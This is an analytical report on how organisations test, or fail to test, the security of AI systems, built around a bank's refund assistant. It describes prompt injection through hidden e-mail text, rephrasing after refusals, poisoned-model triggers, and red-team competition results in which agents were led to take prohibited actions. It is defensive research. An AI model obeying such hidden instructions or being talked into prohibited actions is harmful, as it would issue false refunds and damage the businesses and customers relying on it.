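If the filter stops 300 e-mails with instructions hidden in white text, the bank has shown that it stops more than 99% of e-mails like those. Instructions in ordinary black text are a different attack, which could still succeed 40% of the time. Repeating the same e-mails can also mislead. Sending 30 e-mails ten times each gives 300 trials but only 30 different attacks. If they all fail, the bank can conclude only that attacks with new wording would succeed less than about 10% of the time, not less than 1%.

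Attackers also learn from failed attempts. If an e-mail about a card fee is refused, the customer can rephrase the request, split it over several messages, or pose as a member of staff. A test that sends one message per attempt without following up will miss most of these tactics.

Public competitions give some idea of how well AI agents withstand repeated attacks. Towards AI's *Actual Status of AI Agents Safety*, a blog article, summarises one held on the platform of Gray Swan, an AI security company. Participants attacked agents in 44 realistic scenarios, which included e-mail assistants and sales systems with customer records. Attempts to make an agent take a prohibited action succeeded 15.9% of the time. Nearly all the agents failed within 10 to 100 attempts.

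The article questions parts of the method, but the second result would not be surprising even if nobody had learned from failure. At a success rate of 15.9% per try, ten independent tries have an 82% chance of at least one success. That rate is an average, and results differed between agents and between participants. For a bank with an assistant on a public e-mail address, the practical question is how many attempts a customer can make before somebody notices.

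*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, a centre within NIST, presents competitions as a way to assess AI systems under adversarial pressure. CAISI worked with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers on a research paper about one such competition. A competition brings in far more attackers than a bank could hire, and they think of more attacks to try. But they attack invented deployments, so their success rate won't apply directly to an assistant with different tools and a 200-euro limit.

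### What red teaming leaves out

The result of a red-team exercise depends on the testers' skill and how much time they spend. If two consultants spend a day on the bank's assistant and obtain no refund, the assistant may be strong or the consultants may have been inexperienced. A reader can't tell which from a report that records only "no critical findings". A record of 600 attempts over five days by people who had broken similar assistants before is better evidence, although it can't rule out an attack that nobody thought of.

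Red teaming is also a poor way to find certain faults. If none of the 300 trials contains a poisoned model's trigger, the rule of three cannot put a limit on the risk from that trigger. For model extraction, the useful test is to have a colleague copy the model over several weeks and see whether the monitoring detects it.

Even a thorough exercise gives the bank only part of what it needs for its register. It can show that 10% of working attacks get past the filter, but the bank has to use its logs to estimate whether customers will send 20 hostile e-mails a year or 2,000. Red teams may also prefer clever attacks to dull ones because they make a better report.

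### How many organisations have tested

The most recent figures come from a survey that Boston Consulting Group (BCG) announced on 8 December in *Attackers Have Found a New Target* (2026). BCG surveyed 1,000 senior leaders worldwide and compared the best-prepared 16% with a middle group, according to EconoTimes' *BCG Survey Flags Attacks on AI Systems as Defensive Programs Remain Limited* (2026).

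| Control | Best-prepared 16% | Middle group |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps an inventory of its AI | 94% | 75% |
| Assesses the security of its AI providers | 93% | 69% |
| Has tested most of its AI-security controls | 67% | 31% |
| Has a way to stop a running AI system | 57% | 27% |

The groups differ most on testing. In the middle group, at least 44% of organisations kept an inventory but had not tested most of their controls. Even in the best-prepared group, a third had not tested most of theirs.

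BCG put organisations in the "best-prepared" group if they had funded programmes to counter AI-powered attacks. A bank could qualify by buying software that detects AI-written phishing, even if it did nothing to protect its own AI assistant. Organisations that prepare for AI-powered attacks evidently also tend to protect their own AI systems, perhaps because those with large security budgets do more of both.

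EconoTimes doesn't report what share of all 1,000 leaders' organisations had tested most controls, but it is probably between 11% and 37%. The lower figure counts only the organisations in the best-prepared group that had done so (67% of 16%). The upper figure assumes that every other organisation tested at the middle group's rate, though some presumably fall below it.

IANS asked a less demanding question. It reports on its results page that 29% of organisations had tested their AI security and 71% had not tested their AI systems at all. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*, describes the 29% more narrowly, as organisations that had carried out adversarial testing. If the survey asked only about adversarial testing, "not at all" overstates the result, because the 71% would include any organisation that had only reviewed its controls on paper.

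It is also unclear whether IANS ran one survey or two. Lagonsin attributes the 29% to an earlier benchmark study by IANS and Artico Search, while IANS says its later report on CISOs' confidence analyses the same benchmark data in more depth. If the 29% comes from the same 113 CISOs, it represents about 33 organisations, and the true share among similar organisations could plausibly be between 21% and 38%.

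Pentera, which sells automated attack testing, found a much higher rate. Its *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026) surveyed 300 American companies with at least 3,000 employees in December 2025, and 52% of them included AI in their adversarial testing. In answer to another question, only 4% said they had not yet added any AI-related scenario to their red teaming.

The list of scenarios clarifies the second question. The most common, apparently at 72%, was phishing and impersonation with AI-generated material, so a company that sent its staff a fake e-mail written by a chatbot would count as having tested against an AI-enabled attack. Prompt injection was apparently at 68%, which is hard to reconcile with the 52%, since a company can hardly test for prompt injection without including an AI system. Some respondents may have counted paper exercises or overstated their testing.

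Other surveys cover organisations' assessment processes. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of organisations had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* reports that the sample was 804 people from 92 countries, including academics and civil-society leaders as well as executives. The increase is large and probably reflects a real change in procedure, but an organisation could count a questionnaire sent to the supplier as an assessment, even if nobody had tested the tool by attacking it.

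The 64% is also made up of two groups, the 40% that review their tools periodically and the 24% that assess them once. A single assessment can't detect the developer's later updates to the model, so at most 40% do the kind of repeated testing the bank's filter needs.

Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026) found that 56% of respondents had no formal process for testing the security of their generative AI applications, or tested only ad hoc. At most 44% therefore tested regularly. The 56% would include an organisation that had attacked its assistant thoroughly but only once, so it isn't the share that had never tested. According to TechInformed, the sample was 1,042 security and IT professionals in early 2026. Check Point sells security products, some of which would fill the gaps the report describes.

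Check Point also found that only 7% always scanned AI models for vulnerabilities or malicious code before deployment, which could catch a tampered file from a public site. Written AI security policies were in place at 45%, but only 14% both enforced and audited them. An audit is close to what a risk manager means by a control test, but an auditor can confirm that clerks sign for large refunds without testing how the assistant responds to a hostile e-mail.

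HiddenLayer, which sells simulated attacks on AI systems, published a figure for testing in 2024 but apparently no comparable one in 2026. BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI* (2024) reports that 14% of the IT leaders in HiddenLayer's survey of 150 people said their companies were planning and testing for adversarial attacks on models. HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) calls adversarial testing "uneven" but gives no figure. That page mentions more than 500 security professionals, while the press release, HiddenLayer (2026), mentions 250 IT and security leaders.

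SandboxAQ, which sells security software, surveyed more than 100 senior security leaders in the United States and the EU in 2025 and found that 28% of organisations had carried out a full security assessment specific to AI (BetaNews, *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place*, 2025). This share falls between the HiddenLayer and IANS figures.

### Why the figures differ

| Source | What counted | Share | What the sponsor sells |
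|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | A process to assess AI tools before deployment | 64% | Nothing comparable, but its partner Accenture sells consulting |
| Pentera, 2025 | AI within the scope of adversarial testing | 52% | Automated attack testing |
| Check Point, 2026 | Formal testing that is more than ad hoc | At most 44% | Security products |
| BCG, in EconoTimes, 2026 | Most AI-security controls tested | Probably 11% to 37% | Advice |
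| IANS, 2026 | Adversarial testing | 29% | Advice to security leaders |
| SandboxAQ, in BetaNews, 2025 | A full AI-specific assessment | 28% | Security software |
| HiddenLayer, in BetaNews, 2024 | Planning and testing for attacks on models | 14% | Simulated attacks and other AI security |

The wording of the questions accounts for much of the spread. Suppose the bank sends its developer a security questionnaire every year. Its annual penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into its computers, covers the server that connects the assistant to the refund system, but nobody has ever tested the assistant itself by sending it a hostile e-mail. The bank could truthfully answer yes to the World Economic Forum's question, and probably to Pentera's, but it should answer no to those from IANS and BCG.

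The samples differ as well. Pentera surveyed only large American companies, and every respondent was at least a vice-president. Large companies are more likely to hire testers, and a senior executive may know that a test took place without knowing what it covered. The World Economic Forum's respondents include people who don't run security teams. The surveys also differ in date, which matters because results can change a lot in a year. In one survey, the share of organisations assessing their AI tools rose by 27 points from one edition to the next.

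The effect of commercial interest on these figures is hard to trace. A firm that sells testing can benefit from a low rate, which suggests that customers are falling behind, or from a high one, which suggests that everybody else is already buying. Pentera, which sells attack testing, found the highest rate of it in the table. IANS and Artico Search present their data as free of vendors' bias, though IANS sells advice to CISOs and Artico Search recruits them.

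The two figures that come closest to describing an attack on the organisation's own AI are Pentera's 52%, which covers large American companies and uses a loose definition, and IANS's 29%, which comes from a small sample. Neither company asked about success rates, numbers of trials or retests after a model change. No survey here measures the share of organisations that have tested a control as thoroughly as the bank's filter requires, but it must be lower than the share that have done any adversarial testing.

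### CISOs' risk ratings and untested controls

According to Lagonsin, IANS's survey in April and May 2026 also asked CISOs to rate their current AI risk out of 10. The average rating was 3.7 among those with mature AI security programmes and 7.8 among those with immature ones.

A CISO who rates a risk at 3.7 is estimating residual risk, which depends on how well the CISO thinks the controls work. The same person also rates the programme's maturity. A CISO who is optimistic about the security team's work would report high maturity and low risk, so the two ratings would be consistent even if the controls stopped nothing.

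Mature programmes may well reduce risk. Refund limits and narrow permissions work whether or not anyone has attacked them, and a programme may count as mature partly because it includes testing. But 29% of the CISOs' organisations had done adversarial testing, which limits how many of the low ratings can be based on evidence from testing. If half of the organisations had mature programmes, and that half included all of the 29%, 42% of the mature programmes would still be untested. The figure of half is only an illustration, because IANS's published summaries don't give the size of the mature group.

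Test results could lead a CISO to rate a threat lower, for example if a filter stops 290 of 300 attacks, or higher, if a tester repeatedly obtains refunds from the system. Pentera reports that 80% of companies that run penetration tests every quarter were at least somewhat confident in their AI security, compared with 71% of those that test once a year. Pentera calls this a strong correlation, but the gap is only nine percentage points, the tests may not have covered AI, and well-funded security teams probably have both more tests and more confidence.

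Only 1% of Pentera's respondents chose "very confident", which meant their AI defences were well prepared and tested. Since 52% included AI in their adversarial testing, nearly all of those who had tested did not choose that answer. They may have found weaknesses, or realised how much they had not tested.

Organisations can also rate a threat low because they do not know whether they have been attacked. In HiddenLayer's 2026 survey, 31% of organisations did not know whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the past year.

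IANS could distinguish belief from evidence by publishing separate average ratings for mature programmes that had tested their controls and those that had not. A single organisation can make a similar comparison by scoring its risk twice, first counting every control and then counting only those that have passed a test. The bank's assistant would score "low" risk the first time and "high" the second.

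## Why few organisations have tested their controls

The bank could test its e-mail filter in about a week and check whether the "low" rating in its risk register is right. There are at least eight plausible reasons why organisations leave such controls untested. Researchers have interviewed people who attack AI systems professionally and read hundreds of suppliers' policies, but their findings usually explain an untested filter only by inference.

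### Tests that come late and bring bad news

The most direct evidence on timing and incentives comes from China. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people who worked in or close to red teaming of generative AI, including company testers, contractors, product managers and university researchers. More than half had under a year of experience. Most looked for harmful output, such as biased or pornographic material, rather than attacks like the one on the bank.

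Testing usually came late. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. By then a serious finding can mean a redesign and a delayed launch, so managers have a reason not to want one. Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. In one project, managers liked the testers' fake disaster report and thought of using it for publicity. The testers later got into a weather-prediction system through a back door and paused the sensors linked to it. When they showed that the flaw lay in the system's basic design, the managers ordered them to stop. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the defenders should be allowed to win.

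A second pattern, mediocrity, is to test only as much as a regulator checks. One expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online shop said the company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

The third pattern is inertia. Testers who work closely with developers start to share their assumptions, and one interviewee thought this made them less creative. A manager told another interviewee to skip any attack already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it. A bank that followed this advice would never test its filter with white text, the trick a dishonest customer is most likely to look up.

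The same incentives probably exist at the bank. If the assistant fails a test, the head of customer service has to delay it or take away its power to pay refunds. If a test prevents an attack, nobody sees the benefit. A failed test also changes a "low" risk rating to a "high" one that somebody has to deal with.

However, everyone in the study worked where red teaming already happens, so the study explains late, narrow or ignored tests better than the absence of tests. The sample is also small, and the researchers found some interviewees through others. Late testing also happens outside China. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025), a review of earlier research, reports that developers of ordinary software often address security only after they have finished building. Yet large companies routinely pay for penetration tests of ordinary software, so fear of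 bad news cannot be the whole explanation.

### Who knows how to test, and who gives the order

Few people know both machine learning and security. A penetration tester may not know how a model responds to unusual text, and the engineer who built the model may never have learned to think like an attacker. Appel cites a study in which almost two thirds of machine-learning practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the study mentioned. Appel partly blames universities, which teach students little about securing models. Most of the organisations that Microsoft's researchers interviewed in 2020 also lacked the tools to secure their models.

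For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity. People with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. The sample is too small to support much of a conclusion. The two p-values for security were 0.017 and 0.035, against 0.056 and 0.101 for machine learning, so one of the machine learning results only just missed the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers made six such comparisons, and with a cut-off adjusted for that, about 0.008, neither security result would be significant either.

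An organisation can also be concerned about an attack but lack the skills to test its defences. Hostile e-mails consist of ordinary sentences, and someone on the bank's fraud team could write convincing ones. The skills shortage matters more for finding a hidden trigger in a model or calculating an evasion input. An organisation can hire specialists for those jobs, so the shortage makes a test more expensive but doesn't rule it out. Automated tools could lower the price, but 11 of the red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed did not rely on them despite having high hopes for them, and called the existing ones inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

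Someone also has to order the test. In the survey by Zeltser and Yu, one in eight respondents said their organisation had not decided who was responsible for AI security. At the bank, a test needs the consent of customer service, a tester from the security team and a copy of the payment system from the IT department. Each department can reasonably wait for another to ask. But the survey measured controls rather than tests, and an organisation may not have assigned responsibility because it cares little about the problem.

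Even having an owner may not be enough to get controls tested. The managers in the weather project had the authority to order attacks but stopped them instead. Red teamers often have little standing to object. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

### Suppliers that customers can't inspect

A bank that rents its model can't examine the weights or the training data, and may not know whether it is allowed to attack the model as a test. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 companies that sell AI products handle reports of security flaws. They found no reporting channel at 36% of the companies. A disclosure policy tells outside researchers how to report a flaw and which attacks count, but only 18% of the companies mentioned AI flaws in theirs.

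Where policies did mention AI, they treated attacks very differently.

| Type of flaw | Times policies accepted it | Times policies excluded it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding a flaw. Eight wanted proof of real impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five objected that researchers could not reproduce the flaw reliably. Four accepted the risk as low, and two said they had no direct way to fix it. A bank that reported that its assistant was vulnerable to hidden instructions could therefore be told that the model was working as expected.

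Researchers also risk legal action if they test without permission. A safe harbour gives them some protection, and 67% of policies that mentioned AI included one, compared with 18% of those that didn't.

These policies cover outsiders who look for flaws, while a paying customer's rights depend on its contract. A company whose policy does not mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had such a policy and fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection.

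The bank also owns most of what it needs to test, including the filter, the assistant's instructions and the refund limit. It should still check its contract before sending hundreds of hostile messages through a supplier's model. Dependence on suppliers better explains why training data goes untested than why the filter does.

Financial firms have some help with suppliers. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) summarises guidance from BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, which wants supplier contracts to include audit and access rights. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risk in finance, several firms can share one test of a common supplier if separate tests might harm its other customers.

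DORA also puts the financial system's critical suppliers under EU overseers, who assess how those suppliers test their systems and controls. Suppliers that don't cooperate face daily penalties of up to 1% of their average daily turnover for at most six months, so the maximum total is about 0.5% of a year's turnover.

### No agreed pass mark, and results that expire

A manager may hesitate to pay for a test if nobody can say what a good result is. *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires "an appropriate level" of cybersecurity for high-risk systems but sets no maximum success rate for attacks. The paragraph that tells the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness does not mention cybersecurity. The article requires developers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions, but not how often attacks succeed. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in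 the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

Technical standards could provide the missing detail. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, and the rest are still in development.

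The bank can test its filter without waiting for a standard, because it already has its own pass mark of 62.5%. A common pass mark matters more to outsiders, such as an auditor comparing ten banks or a customer choosing between two suppliers.

Test results also go out of date. If a full test takes five days and the developer updates the model every two months, testing each version from scratch would take 30 days a year. The bank can reduce that by saving its hostile e-mails, having software resend them after each update, and running the five-day search for new attacks only once a year. The time retesting takes is therefore a better reason to test selectively than to never test. Nobody has measured how many organisations it deters from testing.

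### When not testing is reasonable

A test is worth paying for only if the result could change a decision. Suppose a smaller bank expects five hostile e-mails a year, and 5% of them succeed, with each success costing $4,000. Its expected loss is $1,000 a year. If a test costs $10,000 and leads to a fix that costs nothing and stops every attack, the bank needs ten years to recover the cost. For the first bank, with an expected loss of $400,000 a year, it would take about nine days.

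The smaller bank is right to spend the money elsewhere, and a survey that counts it among organisations that haven't tested their controls makes it look more careless than it is. Appel similarly argues that choosing defences is always partly an economic decision, because they cost money and often make a model less accurate. Many practitioners who dismissed attacks in the 2022 survey had sensible reasons, such as outsiders having no access to the data. Some of their employers may have skipped tests for the same reasons, though the survey didn't cover this.

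The weak point in this argument is the estimate of five e-mails, because a bank that has never looked for hidden text has little basis for it. The résumés at hireEZ show that such text can turn up once somebody searches. The calculation is also a poor guide to rare disasters and leaves out harm to other people, so it suits a refund assistant better than a developer's model weights.

If a risk manager records the estimate and the cost of the test in the register, others can challenge the decision whether to test. An entry of "None" doesn't show whether anyone considered a test.

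### What the law requires

The AI Act gives deployers no explicit duty to test for attacks on AI systems. Article 15 requires developers to design high-risk systems that withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The article does not require the deployer to test the system by attacking it, and a bank satisfies the monitoring duty by following financial rules on internal governance.

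The EU postponed these duties in 2026, partly because the standards were late, so they do not apply yet. They will probably never cover the bank's refund assistant. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the high-risk uses, but the assistant answers complaints about card fees and does not score credit.

DORA is stricter and already applies. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, a law firm's copy of the testing rules, shows that all but the smallest financial firms must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The testers must be independent, and firms must fix what the testers find. Firms selected by regulators must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. In these tests, testers imitate real attackers against live systems. DORA TLPT's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing,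 explained*, an unofficial guide, gives January 2028 as the deadline for the first round.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Developers of high-risk systems | Appropriate resistance to attacks | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Oversight, monitoring, logs and reports | The same |
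| DORA, Article 24 | EU financial firms, except the smallest | Yearly tests of systems behind critical or important functions | Since 17 January 2025 |
| DORA, Article 26 | Firms that regulators select | An imitation attack on live systems every three years | First round by 17 January 2028 |

DORA still leaves the bank a lot of discretion. The bank may decide that its assistant doesn't support a critical or important function. If the assistant does support one, the law requires "appropriate tests" and gives examples that range from questionnaires and scans to penetration tests. The usual yearly test of the assistant's server might therefore be enough, unless the bank's supervisor objected.

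German financial firms have more specific advice. BaFin's non-binding *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (December 2025) applies DORA to AI and has a section on testing. QA Financial's *Europe's AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk* reports that the regulator pointed to simulated poisoning and evasion attacks, and to penetration tests that look for weaknesses specific to AI.

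The New York State Department of Financial Services requires many of the firms it supervises to run penetration tests every year. Its October 2024 letter explained how existing cybersecurity rules apply to AI and added no new requirements. A firm can comply by testing its network without testing how its AI model handles e-mail.

The gaps in these rules are clear from their wording, but their effect on testing is inferred. More than half of the large American companies in Pentera's survey included AI in their adversarial testing, although EU law did not require most of them to. European financial firms have had a yearly testing duty for almost two years, but none of the published testing rates covers them separately. A stronger duty could also lead to more tests of the wrong kind, such as those based on lists of forbidden words.

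### Controls that are still new

Some controls may be untested because they are new. In a BCG survey, 71% of organisations needed at least three months to put a control into operation, and many of the defences counted in BCG's earlier survey were still pilots. An organisation that tests all its controls each January and doubles their number by December will then have tested only half of them, even though it never skipped a test.

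Suppliers' policies show that much of this activity is recent. Piao and colleagues found that three vendors changed their policies' wording on AI in 2021 and 2022 combined, seven in 2023, and at least 20 in 2024.

A bank could test its filter before switching it on, when a failure would be easiest to fix. Some of the relevant controls, such as payment limits and rules on clerks' approval, existed long before language models. A bank can test whether an assistant gets round these as soon as it connects the assistant.

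### Comparing the explanations

| Explanation | What researchers have measured | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and incentives | Late tests and pressure on testers, in 17 interviews | The same pressure stops organisations from testing at all |
| Skills | Low awareness of attacks | Lack of skill prevents tests, and not just price |
| Ownership | How many organisations have no owner for AI security | No owner means no test |
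| Suppliers | Public policies of 264 vendors | Customers' contracts are equally restrictive |
| Pass mark and expiry | Late standards; large differences between models | Doubt about results puts organisations off |
| Low likelihood | Practitioners' reasons for dismissing attacks | Their employers skipped tests for those reasons |
| Weak obligation | The wording and dates of the laws | Stricter laws would produce useful tests |
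| Newness | Time needed to introduce controls | Organisations will test them later |

Incentives are the best-supported explanation, because people who run tests described the pressure on them directly. Incentives and the lack of an owner also explain the bank's case well. Skills, suppliers and low likelihood explain less of it, because the bank's filter test needs few rare skills, mostly involves the bank's own software and costs little compared with its expected losses. Skills and suppliers probably matter most for a company that wants to check a rented model for hidden triggers.

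If controls go untested mainly because they are new, testing rates should rise as the controls age, without anyone intervening, but if managers fear the results, rates could stay low for years. The World Economic Forum reported a sharp rise in processes for assessing AI tools, which fits the first explanation, but setting up a process doesn't expose a manager to bad news in the way that a test attack does.

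Researchers could separate some of the causes by offering a random sample of organisations a free test by skilled outsiders. Those that accepted had probably not tested before because they lacked money or skills, while many of those that refused would have another reason, such as fear of the results or a belief that attacks are unlikely.

### What has made organisations test

The clearest cases of testing involve someone who can block a product. Ren and colleagues interviewed a tester who worked on an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually. Her team simulated crowds of users sending the AI different commands and tricky questions. At first the results fell short of what the company needed for release on Apple's App Store, and this shortfall put the company under a lot of pressure. The Chinese authorities' lists of sensitive terms also led to tests, though narrow ones.

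DORA's legal duty to test was expected to have a similar effect. Its preamble argues that weaknesses go undetected where testing is not required, and that many financial firms were unlikely to adopt testing on a meaningful scale by themselves. This argument supports having the law but does not show that it has worked for AI.

A manager loses when a test finds a flaw, but a bug bounty pays a researcher for finding one. Piao and colleagues found bounties at 40% of AI vendors, and cite earlier research in which such programmes brought in more reports, often for less than the cost of internal security work. Of the 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, nine paid more for these than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. A bank could do this on a small scale by paying a bonus to any employee who gets a test copy of the assistant to issue a false refund.

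Making attacks easier to produce can also help organisations test their controls. One of the contractors in the Chinese study needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a model, but good examples were scarce. He had ChatGPT rewrite each one in many versions, and the rest of the team adopted the method. Eventually the red team took over from the defenders in leading the company's exercises.
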